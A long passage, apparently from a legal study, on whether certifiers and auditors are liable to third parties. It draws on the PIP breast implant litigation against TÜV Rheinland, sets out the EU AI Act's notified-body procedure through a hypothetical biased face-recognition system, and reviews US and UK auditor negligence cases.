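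The Court began with the wording of the directive, which required a notified body to inspect the manufacturer's premises and return periodically but said only that it "may" come unannounced. The notified body therefore had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. Several parties argued from this wording that all such measures were optional.

The Court disagreed, because the directive also required a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate when the manufacturer no longer met the requirements. That obligation would mean nothing if the body could ignore signs of trouble. The Court concluded that a notified body has a "duty to be alert". If it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can remain in force.

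The Court held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who receive the devices, but that this did not by itself give those people a right to damages. The directive did not mention such a right, and the requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance was not enough to imply one. National law would decide when a careless notified body had to pay damages, provided that it treated these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and did not make them practically impossible.

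Under *Schmitt*, a notified body must act on evidence, but the Court did not define how hard the body must look for it. If the only evidence is in records that the body has no general duty to read, it might never open them and so never come under the duty to investigate.

### The German cases

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. The lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious, so its duty to be alert had not required it to take further steps.

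In February 2020 the same court ruled on a public health insurer's claim for the cost of removal operations. It refused to extend the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland to patients, but it held that the statutory rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients. The court sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg to examine whether TÜV Rheinland had broken those rules. A German patient could therefore sue a notified body in principle, but she still had to prove a breach.

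TÜV Rheinland announced in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that the last German claim against it had failed, after 20 regional and 17 higher regional courts had issued more than 240 dismissals. It added that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

TÜV Rheinland overstates these decisions when it reads them as a unanimous finding that it did its job properly. The appeal court in Schmitt's case had rejected her claim partly because it thought that certification was not meant to protect patients at all, a ground that the EU Court and the 2020 ruling have since removed. A dismissal on that ground is little evidence of how carefully anyone had audited PIP. Still, no claimant in those proceedings persuaded a German court that the auditors had seen, or should have seen, a warning sign.

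### The French cases

In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon, France, held TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company liable, and TÜV Rheinland had to pay €5.8 million in provisional damages to about 1,700 women. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015 because the claimants had shown no fault. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le certificateur TÜV mis hors de cause* reported that the women were then supposed to pay the money back.

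In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned that reversal. According to a later written answer from the French government, published by the Assemblée nationale, it did so because the Aix court had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it bought far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold. Schmitt had made much the same point about the invoices.

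Three appeal courts issued conflicting rulings in the first half of 2021. Versailles decided in TÜV Rheinland's favour in January. In February the court in Aix, which had cleared the company six years earlier, upheld two later Toulon judgments against it. The court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, but turned away 6,205 others whose papers did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV Rheinland at fault, but only for a limited period.

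On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled on these appeals, and its judgments contain the facts that the German claimants had lacked. In the case from Aix, it relied on evidence from the criminal investigation (Cour de cassation, 2023). Auditors from both TÜV companies had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was among the first steps of a surveillance audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, yet that year it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. At around 300 grams each, they would have needed about six tonnes of gel.

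PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the computer records but left the entries for NuSil intact. Anyone who compared those entries with the production figures would have seen that the implants must contain something else. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would have confirmed this.

In the Paris case, the auditors had recorded large and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, monitoring of incidents that harmed patients, and complaint handling. They had been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in 2006. The Cour de cassation (2023) accepted the Paris court's finding that auditors from the French sister company had played down these departures and recommended keeping the certificate. That company had also grown steadily closer to PIP, managing PIP's commercial relationship with the German notified body and setting the notified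 body's fee.

TÜV Rheinland France objected that it was a mere subcontractor and that only the notified body could decide on further measures or on the certificate. The objection failed because, under French law, a third party harmed by a breach of contract can sue the party that broke it, and TÜV Rheinland France had undertaken to audit carefully.

The Cour de cassation confirmed that both companies were at fault but overturned parts of the judgments because the lower courts had been inconsistent about dates. The Aix court held the companies liable for implants marketed from April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004. The Paris court started the period on 1 September 2006, despite finding that the gel purchases were already suspicious before then. The starting date may decide the whole claim of a woman who received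 her implants in 2003 or 2005. The Cour de cassation sent these questions to the appeal court in Lyon, which does not appear to have published a ruling yet.

Shortly before these rulings, the Aix court had set final compensation of between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each for 13 women, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024 a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Great Britain, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant* (2024). Those 605 claimants received an average of about €16,500 each, close to the average for the 13 women. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) lists two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, that again accept the certifier's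 liability.

The French courts also took a broad view of who could claim and for what. TÜV Rheinland argued that the CE mark only lets a product circulate within Europe, so women in Venezuela or Colombia could not blame the certificate. The Cour de cassation answered that the mark inspires trust outside the EU too, and that sales there would have stopped in 2006 if the certifier had done its job. Women whose implants had not ruptured could claim for anxiety, since health authorities had told them to have regular checks and in some countries to have the implants removed. They could claim separately for the affront of learning that the implants contained an industrial gel.

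### "We could not have seen it"

TÜV Rheinland has made the same defence throughout. After the 2018 ruling, it said the fraud "could not be discovered", as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. On this defence, PIP deliberately hid the fraud, and a notified body has no duty to search for hidden fraud because its job is to check the manufacturer's procedures by sampling. TÜV Rheinland was therefore not careless, and even if it was, its carelessness did not cause the harm, because an inspection would not have exposed the fraud.

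PIP's dishonesty settles neither fault nor causation. Manufacturers sometimes lie, which is part of the reason for sending auditors to them.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, in a ruling that became final in 2018. But a victim of fraud can still have been careless in missing it, just as a bank clerk may be careless in accepting a clumsy forgery. PIP could conceal its purchases of industrial gel, but it left in plain view that it had stopped buying the gel it should have used. To cover that up, it would have had to invent deliveries from an outside supplier, which could have contradicted it.

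TÜV Rheinland's strongest argument is that its duty did not extend to comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant production. Under *Schmitt*, a notified body need not routinely read business records, and the professional standards for such audits provide for sampling. TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that the comparison was much harder than it looks in hindsight. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to isolate one gel and one product, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It argued that nobody would do that without already suspecting the gel, and that nothing pointed to the gel. Departures in sterilisation or complaints handling do not concern the gel. PIP's rupture rate was about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers', and rose only at the end of 2009.

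These objections have some force against the Paris court's list of minor failings, since auditors find shortcomings in most factories. They are much weaker against the evidence from 2004. Old stock can explain a year of low purchases, but it hardly explains a year with no purchases and output equal to that of the previous three years, after purchases had already dropped. Under *Schmitt*, the evidence need only suggest that a device may not comply, without identifying the fraud.

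The larger difficulty is that the evidence that triggered the duty to look at purchasing records was itself in those records. The Cour de cassation avoided this circularity because the auditors had examined PIP's orders of their own accord, as part of their routine, and were liable for failing to react to what those orders showed. This also partly explains why the two countries diverged. In Schmitt's case, the courts worked from a record in which TÜV Rheinland had never inspected business records and so had no suspicious figures to react to, whereas the French courts had testimony that auditors had been through the purchasing department several times.

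On this reasoning, a certifier that reads a file takes on a risk it could have avoided by leaving the file unread. The Aix court had guarded against this more firmly by holding that the duty to be alert was stronger for products already suspected of endangering patients, as breast implants were, and by requiring the certifier to verify where the raw materials came from. That is a better rule for patients, but it is hard to reconcile with the EU Court's statement that there is no general duty to examine business records.

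The French courts found that auditors who arrived at PIP without warning would have discovered the fraud. Employees moved the drums of industrial gel only after hearing that an audit was coming, and outside audits they took no special care to hide the orders for it. TÜV Rheinland called the courts' finding pure assertion, arguing that an unannounced visit is a check on a particular concern, with none of the powers of a police search. State inspectors did find the substitution in two days in 2010, although by then the rupture rate had risen.

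Testing the implants would have been another way to detect the wrong gel. PIP used it in only part of its production, so a single test might have missed it. But if half the implants in the warehouse had contained it, a random sample of five would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

A certifier can defend itself by showing that it was deceived, but only if no warning sign reached it. The German courts found that none had. The defence fails if auditors had the relevant figures and did not compare them, even if the deception elsewhere in the factory was skilful.

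### Unannounced audits after PIP

In September 2013, before the courts had settled how thoroughly notified bodies must examine manufacturers, the European Commission issued a recommendation on audits, which Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* describes as a response to the PIP scandal. The recommendation asked notified bodies to visit every manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often where devices carried a high risk or there was reason to suspect a problem. At least two auditors were to spend at least a day on site. Notified bodies were also to check that the quantities of crucial raw materials matched the number of finished products.

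The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits, previously only recommended, compulsory. *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux* (Wery, 2017) presents the regulation as a sequel to the implant scandal. Notified bodies must carry out these audits at random at least once every five years, keep the schedule secret from the manufacturer, and test a sample of devices or of the production process. For devices in the highest risk class, their regular surveillance must also include, where appropriate, a check that purchased materials correspond to finished devices. A notified body can therefore no longer say that comparing a manufacturer's gel purchases with its finished implants is beyond its duty.

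Five years is a long interval, but PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half, so the rule would have produced at least one surprise visit. It would probably deter fraud more than that one visit suggests. PIP could use industrial silicone because it had to look honest only on days it knew in advance. If an auditor might come on any day, a manufacturer has to keep drums of it hidden all the time, which is hard in a factory with dozens of employees.

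As drafted, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the Regulation would drop the fixed minimum for unannounced audits and reserve them for cases where there is cause. This would save some of the cost of routine visits that find nothing, which manufacturers and notified bodies have complained about. It would also bring the rules back close to *Schmitt*, where unannounced visits depend on prior suspicion. That suspicion would have to come mostly from visits for which the manufacturer has had time to prepare, so much would depend on how thoroughly auditors compare purchases with output during them.

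### The missing gel in an AI audit

The gel purchases exposed PIP because the gel in an implant must have been bought or made. An AI auditor looking for a similar check should distrust records of data, which a company can easily copy, and examine limited resources such as working hours, computing time and calendar days.

Suppose the American company claims in its file that trained staff review all 200,000 rankings its hiring tool produces each year for CVs with unusual histories. At five minutes each, the reviews take nearly 17,000 hours, or the full-time work of about ten people. If the payroll shows two reviewers, most of the reviews are not happening. The company might also claim that it repeated its full set of bias tests on the final version, when the logs show that engineers finished that version on a Friday evening and released it on Saturday morning. Or the cloud provider, which like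 NuSil is an outside supplier with its own copy of the bills, may have charged for only a small fraction of the computing time that the described training would need, which suggests that the company adapted somebody else's model and did not say so.

An auditor can make such comparisons without access to the model's weights and with little technical skill, so an auditor who had the papers and never compared them would be hard to excuse. But the comparisons catch only providers who give a false account of their own work. The penalty for CV gaps could arise even if the tool's maker did everything its file describes, in which case the purchase records would match the file.

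## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

An examiner has to study the AI system itself to find a defect that the provider's truthful account of its work does not reveal. The AI Act gives notified bodies the right to do this in stages, the last of which is access to the model's parameters. But notified bodies examine few AI systems, and the Act does not settle whether people harmed by a wrongly approved system can sue the body that approved it.

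### Which systems need a notified body

Of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III, only biometrics can require a notified body. That area covers systems that identify people at a distance (usually by comparing faces on camera with a database), sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, or infer emotions. It does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a door that checks whether a face matches the badge presented. Providers can avoid the obligation by fully applying harmonised standards, so fewer systems will probably need a notified body once the standards exist. The standards are late, which is one reason the EU's legislators gave for postponing the high-risk requirements. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

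If a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, acts as the notified body. Any claim by someone wrongly arrested because of such a system would therefore be against a public authority under the rules on state liability.

The other group consists of AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, if the product's safety law requires an outside check. Eleven such laws remain on the list after the removal of machinery. The July 2026 amendments narrowed this group further. AI that serves only user assistance, convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI in a product that needs an outside check only because the product might cause radio interference no longer falls in this group either.

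Langenbucher reports that commentators think providers in the other seven areas may still hire a notified body voluntarily. The July amendments make this less useful because they added a list of the types of AI system for which a body can be designated, and the only Annex III systems on it are biometric. If the American company in the Munich example paid a notified body to examine its hiring tool, the report would presumably have no more legal standing than the three-person audit firm's.

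### Designation and independence

A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in the state where it is established. This public office designates and supervises notified bodies. The firm must have sound quality management and cybersecurity, and enough staff who understand the relevant kind of AI, its data and the legal requirements. It specifies the types of system it wants to assess, using codes for subject and technology, such as machine learning on images or text. The codes could matter in court, because a body that certified a face-recognition system without a designation for image processing could hardly claim to have the necessary skill.

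A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its staff may not help to design, market or use high-risk systems, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It remains fully responsible for any work it subcontracts. However, the provider usually chooses the body and always pays its fee.

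The Commission gives each designated body an identification number and must keep a public list of these bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* summary. That list is the only reliable source for the total, which changes as states add bodies. A firm cannot apply for designation until its member state has a notifying authority, and the deadline for naming one was 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither, so no firm in those six could have obtained a designation.

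Bodies that already certify lifts or medical devices may temporarily assess the AI requirements too, provided that their existing designation included a check of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Since the requirements for AI in products start only in August 2028, this arrangement mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment.

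The July amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must pass the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays the body directly. The amendments do not settle whether a victim of a careless assessment would have to sue the body or the EU.

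### The Annex VII procedure

*Annex VII*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the procedure for biometric systems. The assessment begins with the provider's quality management system. The provider submits its written procedures, the technical file for each AI system they cover, and a declaration that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. A provider that one body has refused may apply to another, but the first must inform the other notified bodies of the refusal, so the second would know of it from the start.

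Next, the body examines the technical file of the particular system, which must include the tests and their results, the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, and possible discriminatory effects. The body must therefore check the figures for individual groups, and a file without them is incomplete.

A notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, and only as far as its task requires. The provider may grant this access remotely. This right may conflict with Article 4a, which exceptionally lets the provider process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but bars it from giving "other parties" access to that data. A provider could argue that a notified body is such a party. The body could answer that its right of access is specific and would mean little if it excluded the data needed to check for bias. In practice, the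 provider might run the body's analysis itself and hand over only totals, but the body would then have to trust the provider to run it properly.

If the file and data leave questions open, the notified body may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.

A notified body can access the trained model, including its parameters, only as a last resort. It must need the access to assess conformity, must have tried all other reasonable means without success, and must make a reasoned request. The provider can still invoke the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

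After the assessment, the notified body issues or refuses a certificate and gives its reasons. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a product. During that time the body carries out periodic audits, and it may visit the provider's development and testing sites and run more tests. The provider must report changes that could affect compliance. Annex VII does not require unannounced visits, which the medical device rules began to require after PIP.

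For AI in products, the notified body has the same rights to data, tests and the model. Jacobs and colleagues describe the law as it stood before July, so they list only those rights and the retraining rule. The July amendments added the review of the quality system and the periodic audits.

### Is it careless never to ask for the model?

A notified body that has certified many systems without ever requesting a model's parameters has not necessarily been careless, because the Act does not let it request them routinely and many questions can be answered without them. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor comparing a classifier's results for two groups gained more from extra queries than from deeper access. To find out whether a face-recognition system makes more errors with Black people than with white people, a notified body needs enough suitable photographs and a working copy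 of the system.

A notified body has a weaker defence if its own tests leave a legally relevant question open. For example, a system might perform well in the body's tests but produce unexplained false alarms in a pilot project. The body can then request access to the model or refuse the certificate. If it approves the system without an answer, it can't defend itself by saying that model access is a last resort, because that last resort was already available.

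Under Annex VII, a notified body must run its own tests only when the provider's tests do not satisfy it, so a body that is easily satisfied may never have to run any, let alone request the model. The duty to be alert under *Schmitt* has a similar weakness, because it begins only when there is evidence of a problem. A court could avoid this problem under Annex VII by asking whether the provider's tests would have satisfied a competent body, regardless of whether they satisfied the body in question. The wording allows that reading, and without it the more thorough stages of the annex would be optional for the bodies that most need them.

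A notified body also has reasons not to request access to a model's parameters. A reasoned request puts the body's doubts in writing, and a claimant can quote them if the body later issues the certificate anyway. The request delays a paying client. It may also reveal that nobody at the body knows how to analyse the parameters, a lack of competence that the notifying authority should have caught.

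A claimant who argues that the notified body should have requested access to the model must also show that the access would have helped. In AuditBench, tools that inspected a model's internals often added little. A claimant will usually have a stronger case if the body ignored something it had already received.

### What a careless body faces

The provider has the most straightforward claim because it has a contract with the notified body. It can claim lost profits if the body carelessly refuses or delays a certificate. Langenbucher also notes that a provider that has compensated victims may have recourse against the body, though a provider that concealed the defect is unlikely to recover much.

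The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if the body no longer meets the requirements or fails in its duties. These measures may hurt a firm that depends on certification for its income more than a lawsuit would, but they do not compensate victims.

The Act's rules on fines have changed the most since the main study of this question. *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, by Winau, Kaiser and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, analysed the Commission's 2021 draft, which expressly provided for fines on notified bodies only for giving authorities wrong, incomplete or misleading information. The current Act, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows fines for breaching notified bodies' main duties, including the duty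 to follow the prescribed assessment procedure. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A provider that gives false answers to a notified body's request can also be fined, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

Winau and colleagues thought that the draft's general clause on penalties also allowed member states to make notified bodies liable to victims. That argument is weaker now because the final clause refers to infringements by "operators", a term that covers providers, importers and users of AI systems but not notified bodies. States can still make notified bodies liable to victims under their own law, as *Schmitt* confirmed for medical devices.

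### The asymmetry argument

Winau and colleagues go through the claims a victim might bring under German law, starting with the contract between the provider and the notified body. German courts extend a contract's protection to an outsider only if the outsider comes into contact with the service much as the client does and the client has an interest in protecting them. The Federal Court of Justice rejected such protection in a case about breast implants. Winau and colleagues expect the same result for AI, because the provider buys an assessment to get market access, and people whose faces a camera scans usually don't see the CE mark.

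They see a better chance in section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, which makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law intended to protect others and can also cover purely financial loss. They argue that the duties in Annex VII are intended to protect others, since the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the assessment exists to secure that protection before anyone uses the system.

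German courts expect a protective law to protect a definable group, and critics object that a face-recognition system could affect an unlimited number of people. Winau and colleagues reply that the Act allows such systems in public spaces only in exceptional cases. This answers the objection only in part, because the prohibition concerns real-time use for law enforcement and leaves other uses to other laws. Critics also say that victims can already sue the provider, but a provider may be insolvent, as PIP was, and much of the harm falls outside strict product liability.

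One argument for making notified bodies liable to victims is that, without such liability, they have an incentive to favour providers. If a body wrongly refuses a certificate, the provider can sue it. If it wrongly grants one and victims cannot sue, it pays no damages for the error. A body in doubt would then do best to interpret the requirements in the provider's favour. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used the same reasoning about medical devices in a 2020 ruling.

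Suppose a notified body thinks there is a 30% chance that a system breaks the rules. A wrongful refusal would cost the provider €500,000, and a wrongful approval would cost victims €3 million. If only the provider can sue, and every justified claim succeeds, refusing has an expected cost to the body of 0.7 × €500,000, or €350,000, while approving costs it nothing. If victims can also sue, approving has an expected cost of 0.3 × €3 million, or €900,000, so refusing becomes cheaper.

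The argument is sound, but the imbalance may be smaller than the example suggests. The provider must also prove carelessness, which is difficult when the requirements are vague, and appealing against the body's decision will often be quicker than suing for damages. The fines in the final Act also give a body some reason to fear a wrongful approval, if authorities impose them. But a refused provider can take its next product to a competing body without proving anything, and a victim has no such power, so the imbalance would remain even if no provider ever sued. Winau and colleagues add an economic model in which liability and fines offset the cost advantage of careless certifiers.

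### Whose claims the insurance covers

Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for their assessments, unless the state assumes liability or carries out the assessment itself. The article does not specify whose claims the insurance must cover, so the requirement alone does not show that the legislators expected victims to sue.

Langenbucher thinks the insurance required by Article 31(9) more likely protects the provider. In her view, the AI Act leaves compensation to the Product Liability Directive, which does not treat certifiers as manufacturers. On this reading, Article 31(9) only allocates risk between the provider and the notified body, and the Act relies on careful selection and supervision of notified bodies to protect everyone else.

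She is right that the duty to insure cannot create a claim, as the EU Court said in *Schmitt*. Her argument that compensation belongs under the directive is less convincing. Product liability law already existed when women sued TÜV Rheinland, yet French courts held the certifier liable for its own fault and the German court accepted that it could be liable. The new directive also leaves national fault-based claims in place. Article 31(9) refers to the body's assessment activities and does not limit the duty to claims by the provider. If national law makes the body liable to victims, the more natural reading is therefore that appropriate insurance covers that liability too.

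The terms of the insurance policy may matter more to a victim than this dispute. Article 31(9) sets no minimum sum and does not specify the countries where harm must be covered. PIP's own insurer had covered only harm in France, and in 2020 the EU Court rejected a German patient's argument that this limit unlawfully discriminated by nationality.

### A face-recognition system in two countries

Suppose in 2029 a company sells a system that scans visitors at stadium gates and alerts the guards when a face matches a list of banned fans. Assume the use is lawful. The company has applied the harmonised standards only in part, so it needs a notified body. The technical file gives an overall false alarm rate of 0.125%, or 25 false alarms among 20,000 test faces. A table further back shows 9 false alarms among 18,000 lighter-skinned people (0.05%) and 16 among 2,000 darker-skinned people (0.8%).

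The difference cannot plausibly be chance. If the system treated everyone alike, we would expect two or three false alarms in the smaller group, and the probability of 16 or more would be below one in ten million. The notified body issues the certificate without mentioning the table in its written reasons. Later, the system falsely flags one darker-skinned visitor in Cologne and another in Lille. In both cities, guards hold the visitor for two hours and break her wrist, and the stadium bans her for the season.

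The provider is strictly liable for the wrist injuries if the system was defective, and the stadium operators are responsible for their guards. If the provider is bankrupt, the notified body becomes a more important defendant. The law of the country where the damage occurred normally governs each claim, so claims over the same certificate fall under German law in one case and French law in the other. The body can't avoid this through a choice-of-law clause, because it has no contract with either visitor.

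In both countries the fault is easier to prove than in the PIP cases. A notified body for implants had no general duty to read the manufacturer's business records, but Annex VII requires this body to examine the technical file, which contained the warning sign. The body may reply that neither the Act nor the standards set an acceptable difference between groups. It does have discretion on that point, but its reasons suggest that it never exercised any, and a competent body would at least have asked for an explanation and run more tests.

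The visitor in Cologne would rely on section 823(2) and Annex VII. She would first have to persuade the court that Annex VII protects the people a system scans, not only those who buy or use it. The 2020 ruling on implants helps her, although patients are easier to define as a group than everyone who walks past a camera. She should be able to prove causation, since the provider could not lawfully have sold the system without the certificate. The notified body might argue that the provider would have retrained the system and sold it anyway. But if retraining had reduced her group's error rate to that of the other visitors, it would have prevented 15 of every 16 false alarms in the group, probably including hers. She could recover her medical costs, her lost earnings, and compensation for her pain and detention. German courts award money for humiliation alone only in serious cases, so the season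 ban would add little.

The visitor in Lille doesn't need to show that Annex VII protects her in particular. As Winau and colleagues point out, French law has a general rule that anyone who causes harm through fault must repair it, including purely financial loss. She can also rely on the notified body's breach of its contract with the provider. The body had the warning sign in front of it, as the TÜV Rheinland auditors did with PIP's purchasing figures. If the court doubts that a careful examination would have kept the system off the market, it can still award part of the damages for the lost chance of avoiding the harm, whereas a German court would normally award all or nothing. French courts compensated women with PIP implants for anxiety, so she could also expect compensation for the humiliation.

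Both visitors first have to obtain the table. The women in the French PIP cases benefited from a criminal investigation, which neither visitor can count on. A French judge can order the production of evidence before a lawsuit begins, while a German claimant usually has to allege specific facts first. If the provider still exists, suing it for the broken wrist may be the better way to obtain the file, because the new product liability rules let the court order disclosure.

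If the provider had left the table out, the body should have noticed the gap, since the file must give accuracy for specific groups. It could then have tested the system on 1,000 darker-skinned volunteers without needing the model's parameters. At a true false-alarm rate of 0.8%, it would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least three false alarms, compared with about 1% at the rate for lighter-skinned people.

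## Auditors and certifiers: liability for a statement others rely on

The notified body in the stadium example breaks rules that legislators wrote partly to protect the people a system scans. A private auditor usually isn't bound by such rules, and its contract is with its client, so an outsider who wants damages has to base a claim on what the auditor's report says. This claim is called negligent misstatement, and it covers cases where someone carelessly gives false information and another person relies on it and loses money. A careless auditor clearly has to compensate its own client, but courts have disagreed for about a century over who else may sue.

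### Who may sue over a careless report

In February 1924 the New York accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co. They supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. The balance sheet gave a net worth of about $1.07 million, although Stern was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of invented sales by hand beneath the true total, and a junior accountant added them in without checking. The seventeen invoices for those sales had no shipping numbers. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money relying on the certificate. Stern went bankrupt, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 against the accountants.

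In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court agreed that the audit was careless but overturned the award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". One careless mistake could make them liable for every loan that anyone made after seeing the certificate. He distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had certified a load of beans and given a copy to the buyer, who overpaid. The weighers were liable because the purpose of their job was to inform that buyer. Touche had worked mainly for Stern, and the lenders' use of the certificate was incidental.

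Cardozo still let lenders sue for fraud. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched Stern's books, and had given its opinion that the balance sheet was a true picture. Anyone who claims to know a fact without knowing it is liable for deceit if it is false, even if they believed it. In Cardozo's words, "Fraud includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none", and accountants owed the lenders a duty not to commit it. The court ordered a new trial on that claim. Touche argued that it had checked a sample of about 200 invoices. The court thought sampling was probably good enough for sales entered in the ordinary way, but not for an entry that had no support in the other books.

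An AI auditor that writes "we tested the version now on sale" after testing whatever the client's server returned risks liability to strangers who rely on that statement. Its opinion that the tool is fair may be careless and still give strangers no claim, but its statement about which version it tested is a factual claim, made with or without checking.

The House of Lords set a similar limit in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had taken over a company called Fidelity and complained that the auditors, Touche Ross, had carelessly approved accounts that overstated Fidelity's profits. The judges held that someone who makes a careless statement is liable for the resulting financial loss only if they gave it to a known recipient for a specific purpose they knew about, and the recipient relied on it for that purpose. Parliament required company audits so that shareholders could exercise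 their rights together at the general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. It made no difference that Caparo already owned some shares or that a takeover bid was foreseeable.

Most American states fall somewhere between New York's rule and liability to everyone who might foreseeably rely on a report. Almost half follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, according to the casebook chapter *Economic Harm*. Under that section, the maker of a careless statement is liable to a limited group of people whom it means to guide, or whom it knows its client means to guide, in a particular transaction or one substantially like it. If a client tells its accountant that it wants a $50,000 loan from some bank, the accountant owes a duty to whichever bank lends that sum. If the client names one bank and then borrows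 from another, the accountant owes no duty to the second bank.

The chapter reprints a 1998 Massachusetts judgment that applied section 552. Nycal had paid $16 million in cash and $18 million in its own shares for control of a company that later went bankrupt. It lost its claim against the company's auditor, KPMG, which had learned of the deal only days before it closed. Nycal objected that the rule rewards auditors for not asking who will read their reports, but the court answered that wilful ignorance is no excuse. New York's rule remains stricter for claimants, because the auditor must also have done something that links it directly to the person relying on the report. A lender's single unsolicited phone call to an auditor was not enough.

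*Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) shows what these limits cost investors. Arthur Young had approved accounts in which Osborne Computer reported a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and put the true result at a loss of over $3 million. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and wanted to send the board a letter warning of weak controls, but his superiors did not send it. The jury awarded about $4.3 million for negligence. California's Supreme Court then ruled that an auditor owes no general duty of care to anyone but its client, and adopted section 552 for negligent misstatements.

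Shore (2000), in *Watching the Watchdog*, would let any investor sue who reasonably relied on an audit report and lost money because the auditor was negligent. Companies buy audits because investors and creditors want them, so he thinks treating these groups as bystanders misunderstands the purpose of an audit.

He is right about the purpose, and the point also applies to AI, where vendors commission audits largely to reassure customers. But Cardozo's worry about scale applies too, and may be stronger for software, because one defective tool can cause the same loss at every customer, while a false balance sheet misleads people about only one company. Suppose an auditor charges €15,000 to test a hiring tool and misses a defect, and 400 employers that relied on the report each pay €50,000 to settle discrimination claims. If it were liable to all of them, the auditor would owe €20 million, more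 than 1,300 times its fee.

### When the harm is physical

The limits above apply to financial loss. For physical harm, section 324A of the same Restatement is more generous to victims. Someone who undertakes a service for another, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third persons, must take reasonable care. A provider who fails to do so is liable for the resulting physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed the victim, or if the client or the victim relied on the service. The victim need not have read anything, because the client's reliance is enough. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware used this section to let a man hurt by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design.

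*Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969) gave consumers a similar basis for suing. Hanberry, a Californian, bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. Hearst's magazine *Good Housekeeping* had approved the shoes, and the makers or sellers of approved products could put its "Consumers' Guaranty Seal" on the goods and in advertisements outside the magazine. Hanberry alleged that Hearst was paid for this and had either not examined the shoes or examined them carelessly.

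The appeal court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead, reasoning that a paid seal implies that someone with some expertise has taken reasonable steps to examine the product independently. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court replied that an endorser who claims special knowledge can be liable for careless opinions too. The court also held that the seal's offer of a replacement or refund did not limit liability for an injury.

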